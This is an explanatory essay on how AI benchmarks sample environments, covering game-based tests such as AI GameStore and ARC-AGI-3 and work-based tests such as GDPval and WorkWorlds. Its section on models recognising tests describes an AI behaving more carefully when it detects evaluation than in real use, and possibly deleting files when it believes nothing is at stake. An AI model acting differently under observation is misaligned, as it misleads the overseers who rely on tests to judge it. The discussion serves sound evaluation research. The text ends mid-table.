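People have already made millions of games, which are environments they can easily teach one another. A game comes with rules, a goal and often an opponent, and its score can serve as the reward. Researchers have proposed several ways to draw a test from games or game-like worlds. The proposals differ mainly in how they weight the environments, which may depend on the grammar of a special language, the tastes of players, a team of designers or a language model.

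### Random games from a description language

In *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011), Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber proposed limiting Legg and Hutter's measure to games. They argued that game scores distinguish among weak players as well as among strong ones, that most games let beginners improve gradually, and that there is a game for nearly every human mental skill.

The games would be written in a *game description language*, which specifies things like boards, pieces, moves and scores, and then drawn at random, with shorter descriptions more likely. A game that takes twice as long to run would be half as likely to be drawn, as if its description were one bit longer. A built-in opponent would add its own length and running time to the game's complexity.

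The agent gets a fixed amount of time with each game and decides when to stop practising. Only rewards after that point count. A program that reasons from the start can begin scored play at once, while a slow learner can practise for most of the time. This reduces the penalty for exploring, although a short total time would still favour fast learners.

Most games drawn this way might be pointless. Schaul and colleagues reply that pointless games wouldn't change how the agents rank, because every agent fails the impossible ones and every reasonable agent masters the trivial ones. This is true in the long run, but if only 5 games in 1,000 separate the agents, the ranking from a 1,000-game test depends on those 5. Schaul and colleagues suggest checking beforehand whether games are playable and learnable.

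The description language plays the same role here as the reference machine in universal intelligence. Noughts and crosses takes two pages to describe in the language of a Stanford game-playing competition, but only six lines in Ludi, a language specialised for board games. The game would therefore have far more weight in a test that used Ludi. Schaul and colleagues call for a "suitably biased" language, so somebody still has to decide which bias is suitable.

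### The Multiverse of Human Games

*AI GAMESTORE* (Ying, Truong, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2026) instead weights games by how likely people are to create and spread them. It defines a *human game* as one that people designed for people to play, and the *Multiverse of Human Games* as all such games that people could make and enjoy. Noughts and crosses would have a high weight, however long its description, because children teach it to each other, while a random program with a score attached would have almost no weight, even if it were very short.

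Ying and colleagues want to measure how close machines come to *human-like* general intelligence, so they propose comparing each machine with people who have had the same time and experience with a game. This purpose justifies a bias towards people. The bias is strong because games suit human hands, eyes and memories, since a game that hardly anyone could learn wouldn't spread.

Ying and colleagues base their case that games represent life on the purpose of play. They point out that many species learn through play, and that studies have associated gaming with better attention and spatial reasoning. They regard games as miniature versions of real activities, and note that people have collected games and passed them on over thousands of years. They argue that an agent that excelled at all of these games would therefore have the range of abilities needed to flourish in the human world.

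The evidence supports the claim that some games exercise some useful skills. It doesn't show that games cover the situations people meet in life, let alone in the right proportions. People play games because they enjoy them, and companies promote the ones that make money. For example, sword fights are far more common in games than tax forms, though most adults deal with tax forms more often.

Games also tend to give quick and clear feedback. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, which introduced a platform where AI models play strategic games against each other, recommends games for their "clear, unambiguous signal of success". By contrast, parents and managers often wait years to learn whether a decision was good, some never find out, and they usually can't start over.

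The Multiverse includes slow games about negotiation or family life, as long as somebody would enjoy them. But they would have little weight if few people made or shared them. Nobody can list every game that people might invent, so any actual test needs a substitute for the full population. Ying and colleagues chose app charts, much as Anderson and Schooler used headlines and e-mails.

### From 7,500 chart places to 100 games

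Ying and colleagues started their test, AI GameStore, with the top 100 games in each of five categories of Apple's App Store (action, adventure, casual, puzzle and board) in 15 countries. This gave 7,500 chart places but probably far fewer different games, because the same game could chart in many countries. They also took the top 500 independent games from Steam, a large online shop for computer games.

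They then filtered the games, setting the popularity and rating limits themselves and using a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to score each game on the last four requirements in the table.

| Requirement | Likely effect on the weights |
|---|---|
| A place in one of the charts | On the App Store side, Australia counts as much as India, and board games count as much as action games. |
| At least 10,000 reviews | New games and games with a small following drop out. |
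| An average rating above 4.5 out of 5 | Games that divide opinion drop out, perhaps including many that people find frustrating. |
| Reasonable to play within a few minutes | Games that need long plans or a good memory for earlier events lose weight. |
| Possible to write in JavaScript with certain libraries | Games with huge, detailed worlds lose weight. |
| A measurable result | Games about building things or exploring a story lose weight. |
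| No need for extensive knowledge of the particular game, as in poker | Skills that take years to develop lose weight. |

The 100 remaining games all count equally, whereas in the definition of the Multiverse a game's weight depends on how likely it is to spread. Popularity helped decide which games got into the test, but once included, a game with a hundred million players counts the same as one with barely 10,000 reviews.

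Three of the researchers rated what each game demands of a player, on a scale from 0 to 5. Visual processing averaged 2.23 and well-timed movement 2.04, while social reasoning averaged 0.50 and memory only 0.20. Of the 70 games with a single main demand, 39 mainly required timing, one social reasoning and none memory. Popular phone games may have this imbalance anyway, so the filters may not have caused all of it. But giving some of these games more weight can't make them a good test of memory.

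Ying and colleagues checked how broad their selection was by comparing descriptions of the 100 games with about 345,000 titles in two game catalogues. The closest matches came from 29 of the 31 largest genre families. AI GameStore therefore has something similar to most kinds of game, though not necessarily in the right proportions. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that it has too few story games, simulations, real-time strategy games and quizzes.

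New variants could fill some of these gaps. In one rebuilt game, a mouse collects cheese while a cat patrols a platform. A volunteer proposed letting the cat chase the mouse through open space, but only when it could see the mouse. The player then has to think about what the cat can see. Two students produced 30 variants in this way, but Ying and colleagues haven't yet used them to test models.

### How faithful are the copies?

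AI GameStore uses new versions of existing games instead of the originals, partly because of copyright and partly because the originals may be in models' training data. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, wrote each version from a description. Automatic tests checked for bugs, and then a researcher played the game and asked the model for corrections. Each game took about half an hour to make. Every game had to work with a keyboard alone, allow pauses, keep a score and give players enough lives to learn from their mistakes.

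Ying and colleagues checked the copies by having 25 people play ten of them and watch clips of the originals and of other games. The players rated the copies' rules and actions 85.6 out of 100 for similarity to the originals and 16.8 for similarity to the other games. This is good evidence that the copies kept the originals' main ideas, although randomly chosen games are a weak comparison.

The appeal of the originals may not have survived as well. Players rated the 100 copies 52 out of 100 for fun, while the originals all had more than 4.5 stars. The scales aren't comparable, and people who review a game have usually chosen to play it. Still, the quality that made people spread a game is central to the definition of the Multiverse, and a two-minute copy may lose that quality.

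### Two minutes against the human median

Ying and colleagues recruited 106 people online (average age 39). Each person played ten randomly assigned games for 120 seconds apiece, so about 11 people played each game. Seven models from 2025, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, played every game three times.

The models were too slow to play in real time, so the *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test, paused the game every second. At each pause, the model received recent screenshots, a description of the game and its own notes, and chose which keys to press during each fifth of the next second. After 120 pauses, it had played two minutes of the game. The models took 12 to 18 times as long as people did.

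Because the games use different scoring systems, Ying and colleagues divided each model's score by that of the median human player:

normalised score = 100 × model's score / human median, with a minimum of 1 and a maximum of 10,000

The overall score is the geometric mean of the game scores, which keeps one enormous score from dominating but sharply lowers the result when a model fails some games. A model that matched the median player (a score of 100) in 50 games and scored nothing (counted as 1) in the other 50 would get √(100 × 1) = 10, whereas an arithmetic mean would give about 50.

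The best model scored 8.5% of the human median (8.3% in a table in the paper's appendix). The top six models' scores were too close to separate statistically. The models scored less than 1% of the human median in 30–40% of the games and between 10% and 30% in most of the others. They beat the median player in a few easy games.

The headline figure therefore depends partly on the minimum of 1. With a minimum of 0.1, the score of a model that got zero in 30–40% of the games would fall from 8.5% to between 3.4% and 4.3%. The exact minimum changes the size of the gap between these models and people, but not the conclusion that the models were far behind. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* has the same difficulty with zeros.

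Slow reactions don't seem to explain the gap, because the models did about as badly in games where timing mattered little. Some of their mistakes were more basic. In a liquid-sorting puzzle, GPT-5.2 kept trying to pour one colour onto another, which the game never allowed. In a game based on *Angry Birds*, it often fired away from the target.

The result also depends on the mix of games. The models together averaged 15.5% of the human median in games that mainly test vision and 3.6% in games that mainly test planning. Weighting the seven groups of games equally rather than by size, including the group with no main demand, would lower the overall figure from about 7.3% to 5.8%. This is only an illustration, because the planning group has four games and the social group has one.

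Gemini 2.5 Pro leads GPT-5.2 by 9.0% to 6.7% on the ten games that Ying and colleagues published, while GPT-5.2 leads by 8.3% to 7.5% on all 100, though both differences are well within the margins of error. The public games also require more than twice as much planning on average, so they are a poor substitute for the full set for readers who care about planning.

Across all 100 games, the seven models ranked much as they do in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, with a correlation of 0.94. This supports the idea that AI GameStore measures something general about models, though seven is a small sample. It also suggests that the games added little information about which models are better, so their main contribution is the comparison with people.

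The revised paper adds that Opus 4.6, running in the coding program Claude Code, scored 12.5% on the ten public games, compared with 5.9% for Opus 4.5 with the usual harness. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence that a better harness can raise scores. But the model also changed, and the margin of error put Opus 4.5's score anywhere from about 2% to 17%, so the cause of the improvement is unclear.

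Two minutes is also very short. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* estimates that an average player can usually work out new game mechanics in under ten hours. It also describes a rival proposal by Julian Togelius, who co-wrote the 2011 paper, and his colleagues, who want an AI model to play and win the top 100 games on Steam or the App Store. Using the original games would restore much of the length and difficulty that AI GameStore filters out. The test would still be limited to bestsellers, and some popular games have no clear way to win.

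Longer tests can also show whether an agent improves with practice. In *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), Epoch AI had AI systems play the complex board game *Earthborne Rangers* repeatedly, and by July 2026 it had seen little evidence that the systems learned from experience. AI GameStore doesn't measure improvement over repeated sessions, so it couldn't reveal this kind of weakness.

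### Unfamiliar games built from basic knowledge

ARC-AGI-3 also uses games, but its designers invent them instead of choosing popular ones. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes abstract, turn-based environments without instructions. Players have to find out what their actions do, work out the goal, and then plan how to reach it.

The environments require no language or facts about the world. They assume only *core knowledge*, which according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) includes basic geometry, a sense of number, an understanding that others pursue goals, and the knowledge that objects still exist when out of sight. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) adds that all humans share this knowledge and usually acquire it before age four.

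This design has an advantage over popular games. If all players start with the same basic knowledge and no other prior knowledge helps, differences in their scores should mostly reflect how well they learn. In a commercial game, someone may do well just because they have played many similar ones. Such experience can matter a great deal. When Dubey and colleagues removed familiar cues from a video game, people took far longer to finish it.

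ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and says that humans can solve every environment. This is partly because ARC Prize used human tests to set the difficulty. The score also depends on how many actions a player needs. The standard for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Leaving out those who didn't finish probably makes the standard harder to beat.

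When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives 7.8% for a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-6 Astra's September scores as 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on another, called the Provider Adapter. In December, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with a provider adapter and that a team called Tufa Labs had won that year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%.

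The standard harness carries forward only the notes a model writes, while the Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a large gain for GPT-5.6 Sol from these features. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% even on its lowest reasoning setting, well above its best result on the standard harness.

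The adapter is arguably closer to the conditions in which humans played, because people remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The standard harness tests every company's model under the same conditions, so it is better for comparing models. At the maximum reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter, so changing what it could remember raised its score by about 36 points on the same games. ARC Prize now plans to publish both kinds of result.

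A single instruction can change an agent's score. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) encouraged an AI agent to stop and report when it ran into difficulty, and a script then told it to continue. Its average ARC-AGI-3 score rose by 1.4 to 7.3 points, depending on the model and its settings. The instruction made little consistent difference on Terminal-Bench, a test of practical computer tasks.

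Rodionov also compared this general agent with one he designed specifically for ARC-AGI-3. The specialised agent did better, although it had no extra information about the games' rules or solutions. Letting a script decide when to restart a game closed between 34% and 60% of the gap. Knowing the format of a test can therefore raise a score even when every game is new.

Any test with a narrow design has this weakness. A developer who can't prepare for a particular ARC-AGI-3 game can still prepare for games that proceed in turns, follow fixed rules and have a definite goal. Astra's improvement shouldn't be attributed entirely to such preparation, though. With the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, and its notes accurately summarised how unfamiliar games worked. This is good evidence that Astra is skilled at discovering rules, at least in games of this kind.

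It is less certain how far the skill extends. ARC Prize acknowledges that the test has a "tightly bounded scope and format" and says that Astra's results don't show it is a general intelligence. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the same action in the same situation always has the same result. A near-perfect score is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent would do in environments where chance matters, people change their minds or the goal is open to dispute.

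ARC Prize also has an unusual target population. It wants to measure the remaining gap between current AI and human learning, so it designs each new version to go beyond what AI can already do. This helps track progress, but it gives extra weight to tasks that are hard for AI at the time. A low score on a new version doesn't mean an AI system would fail at most of what people do.

The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to 62.7% in about six months on the standard harness. Given how fast that was, AI GameStore's 8.5% figure, which describes models from 2025, may be far too low for newer ones. However, we can't infer from ARC-AGI-3 results how GPT-6 Astra would do on AI GameStore.

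### Worlds that programs generate

Inventing environments by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. In 2021, DeepMind's XLand generated three-dimensional landscapes and simple games to play in them, with goals such as standing near a particular object. The training program favoured tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for its current agents. XLand could produce an enormous number of games, but its designers chose the physics and the kinds of object and goal, so all the games were variations on moving around and handling coloured shapes.

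Language models can write worlds with more varied rules. *AUTOENV* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) starts with a theme, which a language model turns into a detailed description with rules, goals and rewards. Coding agents then write the program and fix any errors they find. Making a world costs $4.12 on average. Each program has separate layers for the rules, what the agent can observe and how the world looks, so a designer can change one without changing the others.

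Zhang and colleagues began with 100 themes. They discarded worlds that crashed or couldn't produce valid levels, and they also tested each world with two language models, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1. If the weaker model consistently earned more, they assumed that the rewards were close to random and discarded the world. They considered some of the 65 worlds that passed too easy or too hard, and chose 36 for the final test. Seven language models earned between 12% and 49% of the possible reward.

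The check with two models removes broken worlds, but it may also remove valid ones. In one of Dubey and colleagues' games, people scored below a random agent although nothing was wrong with the scoring. If familiar expectations misled stronger models in the same way, a valid generated world could fail Zhang and colleagues' check. The remaining worlds would then tend to confirm the ranking the researchers started with.

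A small collection can also exaggerate how well a method works, because a method that suits a few worlds may not help in others. Zhang and colleagues tested several ways for agents to improve through practice, such as revising their own instructions. Some added about 8 points in a set of six worlds, but when the researchers applied one of these to all 36, it added only about 3.

Generating thousands of worlds doesn't make the generator less biased. The worlds reflect the text that the language model learned from, as did the learning problems that Claude 2 wrote for Jagadish and colleagues. If that text contains many stories about treasure and few about caring for an elderly relative, the worlds probably will too. They may also be easier for a model from the same family than for other models, because it shares the generator's biases. AI GameStore has a milder form of this problem. One Claude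 model wrote its games and another played them, but the ideas came from human designers.

Zhang and colleagues designed 8 of their 36 worlds to violate common expectations. In these worlds, for example, poison may restore health and water may reduce it, so an agent has to learn from what happens instead of relying on what the words usually mean. The share of such worlds is another weight that the designers chose, and nobody knows how often real life violates expectations in this way.

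## Drawing tests from real work

A firm considering an AI agent for its accounts department wants to know how well the agent would do the accounts. The target population is the work that people would give the agent, so the obvious test is a sample of that work. Psychologists had a complete list of West German cities to sample from, but nobody has a complete list of work. Researchers have instead chosen tasks from high-earning occupations, collected tasks of many different lengths, or studied records of what people already ask AI systems to do.

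### Choosing tasks by occupation and wages

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that OpenAI built from the jobs that matter most to the US economy. OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of gross domestic product. Within each sector, it looked for the five occupations with the highest total wages among those in which at least 60% of tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, were digital. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

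Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. Every task went through at least three human reviews. Half of the 1,320 tasks take an expert four hours or less, and the longest takes 605 hours. OpenAI has published 220 of the tasks, five for each occupation.

In one published GDPval task, the agent is the sound technician for a touring band and must draw a one-page stage plan showing every microphone, amplifier and loudspeaker. A real technician would also put the microphones in place, ask the singers what they can hear and find out why a loudspeaker is humming. GDPval leaves out these duties because it excludes physical work and communication between people. It also excludes tasks that depend on unwritten know-how, personal information or specialised commercial software. Epoch AI describes GDPval as measuring "well-specified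 tasks drawn from selected real-world occupations".

GDPval chose its occupations partly by wages but gave each one the same number of tasks, so despite its name, it doesn't weight tasks by their share of GDP. Suppose one occupation earns ten times as much in total wages as another, and a model matches the experts on 60% of tasks in the larger occupation and 30% in the smaller. The model's average is 45% with equal weights and 57% when weighted by wages.

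Wages are also an imperfect guide to what work is worth. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate a task's value by multiplying the time it takes by the median hourly wage. This method gives no value to unpaid work, such as caring for a relative, and ignores the stakes of a task, so a ten-minute decision that could ruin a company is valued at ten minutes' pay.

*JobBench* (2026) instead selects the work that experts most want to hand over to an agent, and criticises selection by economic value for "telling a replacement story". A well-paid task that experts enjoy could therefore count heavily in a test based on economic value but hardly at all in *JobBench*.

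### What the GDPval results show

In the original study, experts compared a model's work with a human professional's without being told which was which. They judged 47.6% of the work by Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, to be at least as good as the professional's. Every loss counted the same, although some were much worse than others. When other experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost, about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", while the most common was "acceptable but subpar".

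Newer results come from Artificial Analysis, which gives models the 220 public tasks along with web access and tools for running programs. Judges compare the models' work in pairs, and the results produce Elo ratings like those used in chess. On a leaderboard that includes models released up to November 2026, *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points, so the order of these three could easily be due to chance. Artificial Analysis fixes the scale by giving DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a rating of 1600, so the ratings compare models only with each other, not with professionals.

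A different sample of office work can change which model scores higher. Artificial Analysis also runs AA-Briefcase, which has 91 tasks set in four multi-week business projects with thousands of source files. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra rated about 90 points above its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on AA-Briefcase but about 45 points below it on GDPval-AA.

The contents of the tasks may not be the only reason. Astra took 24 turns per GDPval task and Sol took 45, so Astra may have done less work on each one. On AA-Briefcase, Astra's analysis improved but its presentation got worse, so the result also depends on how much weight the judges give to presentation. A firm choosing between the two models would have to decide which test is more like its own work.

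### How agent tests compare with the job market

GDPval is unusually broad. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks with 1,016 US occupations. The researchers used a language model to match a sample of the tasks to the categories in O\*NET, a US government database of what people do in each job. People who checked 90 of the matches agreed with the model about 90% of the time.

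Most of the benchmark tasks belonged to computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Other fields had very few tasks, even though much of their work is digital.

| Field | Share of the field's work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

The skills were unbalanced too. Many tasks involved finding information or working with computers, which Wang and colleagues estimate make up 3.1% and 2.4% of employment, weighting jobs by each skill's importance. Few tasks involved dealing with other people, although most jobs require it. Wang and colleagues suggest that designers favour work that is easy to describe and check. A program can test whether code runs more easily than whether a manager handled a dispute well.

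Together, the 43 benchmarks covered 56.5% of the work categories and 85.4% of the skill categories. These figures are generous, because a single matching task is enough to cover a category. The study also counts tasks without accounting for how closely developers follow each benchmark. If developers mostly watch a few coding tests, the real imbalance may be greater than the task counts show.

Some designers test shared skills to cover many jobs with relatively few tasks. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) designs tasks around skills common to many computer-based occupations, such as data analysis. This works to the extent that a skill is the same from job to job. An analyst in a hospital and one in a supermarket may use the same spreadsheet functions, but they need different knowledge to notice that a number must be wrong.

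Adding occupations is the more direct remedy. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) introduces GDPWorks, a set of 83 tasks that adds 36 occupations missing from GDPval, including environmental scientists and purchasing managers. Its tasks usually come with six reference files, compared with one in GDPval. GDPWorks isn't weighted by GDP either.

### Choosing tasks by how long people take

METR's *time horizon* is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks and times them. It then fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer.

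METR's staff and paid contributors wrote many of the tasks, which mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program must usually be able to score the result, which rules out work whose quality is a matter of judgement. The tasks rarely involve other people, and a single mistake seldom does lasting damage.

A time horizon depends on the kinds of task in the collection as well as on the model. A model might succeed half the time on eight-hour programming tasks and half the time on 30-minute bookkeeping tasks. Its horizon would be eight hours on a collection of only programming tasks. With equal numbers of both kinds at every length, its horizon would be two hours, assuming success falls off equally steeply for both.

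The collection also limits how long a horizon METR can measure. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, it would fail half the time only on tasks longer than any in the collection, so the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve relating task length to success rate.

Wang and colleagues object that human time mixes up a task's difficulty with the ability of the person doing it. For example, METR's first paper on the method, from 2025, found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix problems in METR's code. Estimates of human time can also differ. GDPval's experts put the median time for the 220 public tasks at 5 hours, while *Joules-to-GDP* gives 2.34 hours for GDPval.

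Wang and colleagues prefer to count the steps in an agent's recorded attempt, after combining small actions such as mouse clicks into meaningful steps. This avoids differences between people, but a roundabout attempt could make a task look more complex than it is. Human time also has the practical advantage that an employer can convert it into a cost.

Neither measure shows how often work of each length comes up. Someone might answer 100 five-minute questions for every eight-hour report they write. A model with an eight-hour horizon could still be of little use to them if METR's collection doesn't include the kind of five-minute questions they answer.

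### Choosing tasks from recorded use

AI companies have records of what people ask their models to do. A test designer could draw requests at random from those records, so common requests would get more weight. This is close to Brunswik's idea of stopping someone at random moments in the day, but the records contain only the moments when people used a particular AI system.

Two studies published in 2025 show how much the choice of AI system matters when a test is drawn from usage records. Anthropic's *Which Economic Tasks Are Performed with AI?* matched millions of conversations with its Claude models to O\*NET tasks, and about 37% of them fell under computing and mathematics. *How People Use ChatGPT*, by researchers at OpenAI and several universities, classed only about 4% of messages as computer programming. The categories differ, and the ChatGPT figure includes a lot of private use, but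 a test drawn from Claude records would still contain far more programming than one drawn from ChatGPT records. Both studies left out business accounts, where people probably do much of their paid work.

Recorded use also reflects what people think the models can do. Suppose an office has 500 letters and 500 tax returns to prepare, and its agent gets 95% of letters right but only 20% of tax returns. The staff soon notice, so they give it 450 letters and ten tax returns. A random sample of its recorded work would show a success rate of about 93%. If the office handed over everything, the rate would be 57.5%. The first figure fairly describes how well the agent does the work it gets now, but it would badly mislead a manager planning to replace the staff.

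Patwardhan and colleagues regard usage data as a lagging indicator because people can take years to adopt a new technology. They wanted GDPval to include work that few people use AI for yet.

A record may contain a request and the model's answer, but it often doesn't include the files on the person's computer or show whether the answer was right. Someone has to fill in these gaps before the request can become a test, and doing so may change the task.

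### A company built before its tasks

Tests drawn from real work usually give the agent only the files the task needs. *WorkWorlds* (Hua and Lian, 2026) measured how much this selection changes the results. Hua and Lian reconstructed a pharmaceutical company, which they call PharmaCo, before adding any tasks. They rewrote records donated by a real company so that none matched a real product or person.

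The agent takes the place of a particular employee on a particular date and can see everything that employee could. Two departments, manufacturing science and quality control, had access to 775 files, most of them irrelevant to any one task. Two experts, each with more than ten years in the industry, wrote eight tasks based on real events at the company, such as auditing a change of supplier or assessing a product's shelf life. The tasks had 72 criteria in total.

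Each expert also picked the files they thought each task needed, as the designer of an ordinary benchmark would. They could choose only existing files and couldn't rename or summarise them. They typically picked nine files, about 1% of those in the two departments with 775.

Hua and Lian then tested three models. Each model did each task four times with everything the employee could see and twice with each expert's selection, for a total of 192 runs. The instructions, scoring and computing budget were the same in every run.

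| | Everything the employee could see | Files picked by an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria passed, all models | 68.0% | 76.7% |
| Agent read the evidence it needed | 72.8% | 90.4% |
| Criteria passed when it had read the evidence | 84.2% | 82.7% |
| Files and records read per run | 28.6 | 15.2 |
| Claude Opus 5, criteria passed | 79.5% | 85.8% |
| Grok 4.6, criteria passed | 65.3% | 78.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, criteria passed | 59.7% | 66.7% |

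Picking the files in advance raised the pass rate by 8.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 15.6, so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. The direction is more certain than the size, because the difference stayed between 6.4 and 11.8 points when Hua and Lian left out any one task.

The models lost points mostly because they didn't find the evidence they needed. Once they had read it, they did about equally well in both conditions, so the extra files don't seem to have confused them much. This comparison is less certain than the main result, because the evidence the models found among hundreds of files may have been for easier criteria.

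Preparing a task can make it harder as well as easier. On one task, which asked the agents to defend the company's validation work, they passed 78.7% of the criteria with all the files and 65.7% with the experts' selections, although they found the listed evidence equally often. Hua and Lian suspect that the experts left out related records that would have helped the agents understand that evidence.

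The models kept the same overall order, but the gaps between them changed. Claude Opus 5 led Grok 4.6 by 14.2 points with all the files and by 7.7 with the selected ones. Hua and Lian conclude that much of Opus's lead came from being better at finding evidence. That is plausible, but finding evidence can't fully explain why the models gained different amounts. The selections improved GPT-5.6 Sol's ability to find evidence more than Grok's, yet Sol's pass rate rose about half as much as Grok's.

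### How much depends on the expert?

Swapping one expert's selection for the other's changed a task's pass rate by 6.6 points on average. Hua and Lian treat this as the effect of using a different expert, and note that it is a third of the gap between the best and worst models.

Their detailed results don't fully support that reading. In three of the eight tasks, the two experts had picked exactly the same files. One of these, the shelf-life task, had the largest difference, at 13.3 points. Because the files were identical, that difference must come from the models doing better on some attempts than on others. The average of 6.6 points includes this chance variation, and the experiment has too few runs to show how much of the average would remain without it.

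A mistake that Hua and Lian caught before the experiment is better evidence that the expert matters. For a task about answering a regulator, one expert had left out a document that all 14 criteria depended on. Hua and Lian noticed this when they checked the selections, and the expert added the file. Without that check, the models might have failed nearly the whole task because they lacked the document.

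The study covers one company and eight tasks, which the experts chose rather than drew at random. Pharmaceutical companies keep unusually long and careful records, so the effect could differ in a small shop or a newspaper. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models under test and also graded most of the criteria, but experts who rechecked 240 of its decisions agreed with 93.8% of them.

Lian lists a company, Raycaster, as one of his affiliations. Hua and Lian have published their scores and a fictional sample company, but not PharmaCo itself or the full records of what the agents did, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment. The eight tasks took about 110 hours of experts' time, and the whole study cost roughly $18,000, which is expensive for its size.

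### What prepared tasks leave out

WorkWorlds deals mainly with irrelevant files, but preparing a job for use as a test usually removes other parts of it too, such as the company's history. An old e-mail that looks irrelevant may explain why a figure in this year's report is different, and a designer who keeps only the obviously necessary files is likely to throw it away.

Permissions disappear as well. At work, people can see only some files, and which ones they can see changes over time. In the sample company that Hua and Lian published, a quality employee can't see an approval record until it takes effect. An agent given only the right files never has to work out whether it is allowed to open something, or what to do if it isn't.

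Colleagues are harder to include. In AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis gives agents e-mails and exported chat messages but doesn't let them ask anyone a question during a task. Some tests do have simulated colleagues, such as TheAgentCompany, which is set in an invented software firm. These tests are more useful if the simulated colleagues are as busy, forgetful or badly informed as real ones.

Real colleagues also give incomplete instructions. Patwardhan and colleagues shortened GDPval's requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context. GDPval's full instructions therefore supply context that an agent in a real job might have to work out itself. Even in PharmaCo, reviewers made sure that the files contained the evidence for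 every criterion, whereas a real employee may find that nobody wrote the answer down.

Prepared tasks also tend to be static. PharmaCo's files didn't change during a run unless the agent changed them. AA-Briefcase follows a project from week to week, but each task is a separate run, and the agent doesn't keep its earlier work, though it may get a standard version of it. Separate runs are fairer because one early mistake can't spoil every later task, but the test can't measure whether an agent would notice and repair its own mistakes.

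*The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProEvolve, a system for building environments that change. It starts with a simulated online shop or airline booking service and produces a series of new versions. Each version keeps whatever the latest change didn't affect, as real software usually does. A change can add a feature (such as paying in instalments), create a shortcut to information that used to take several steps to reach, or remove something. ProEvolve then updates the data and tools that depend on the change, and creates tasks that are possible in the new version. It produced 200 versions of the shop with 3,000 test set-ups, and 20 versions of the airline service with 300.

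An agent's score depends on whether it gets the facts it needs, because the right sequence of actions may differ between versions. Li and colleagues found that agents with a memory of earlier versions often used fewer tools but completed less of the task. An agent might remember how to look up a customer's orders and follow the same steps after the shop had reorganised its records. In a test that never changes, the same memory could help without doing any harm, so the two kinds of test could rank agents differently.

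A language model proposes the changes in ProEvolve, following strategies the researchers set, so the mix of changes isn't a sample of how real shops alter their software. If companies mostly make small changes and rarely remove anything, ProEvolve could exaggerate the harm done by old memories.

### When a model recognises a test

A test can contain all of these features and still differ from real use in ways the model can detect. Invented company names, unusually tidy folders or a problem with a neat solution may reveal that it is a test. The standard instructions for AA-Briefcase state outright that the agent is working in a "multi-week simulated workplace scenario".

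This matters because an agent can behave differently when it sees signs of a test. Its training may have included many exercises that looked like tests and rewarded careful answers, so that similar exercises now bring out the same care, even if the agent has no intent to deceive.

Suppose a model protects customers' private data in 99% of the cases it classifies as tests and 90% of the rest. If it classifies 80% of test cases and 5% of real cases as tests, it will score about 97% on the test and 90% in use. Adding more test cases of the same kind would make the 97% more precise without bringing it closer to 90%.

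A test can also make a model's behaviour look worse than it would be in real work. A model that believes nothing is at stake might delete a file that it would leave alone in a real office. If a model behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test, recognition doesn't distort the result. Testers could check for a difference by running the same task with and without the signs that it is a test and comparing the results, although they can remove only the signs they know about.

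Records of real use help because real requests contain the spelling mistakes, missing details and odd combinations of files that designers tend to leave out. But a record shows only what happened after the actions someone actually took. If the agent does something different, such as writing to a customer whom nobody contacted, the tester has to invent the reply, and the invented reply may reveal to the agent that it is being tested.

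## Reporting results when the weights are disputed

Two people can accept every result of a test and still disagree about which agent did better, because they weight the environments differently. More testing won't settle this, but the testers can explain what their weights stand for and show how much the weights would have to change before a different agent came first. They can also report something other than a single average, though the alternatives have drawbacks too.

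### Frequency and stakes

A weight can stand for how often an environment occurs, how much depends on the result there, or the product of the two. Frequency is the right weight for estimating what share of its jobs an agent will do correctly. Someone choosing between agents usually needs to consider the stakes as well.

Suppose a firm wants an agent to handle payment requests, a few of which are fraudulent.

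| | Ordinary requests | Fraudulent requests |
|---|---|---|
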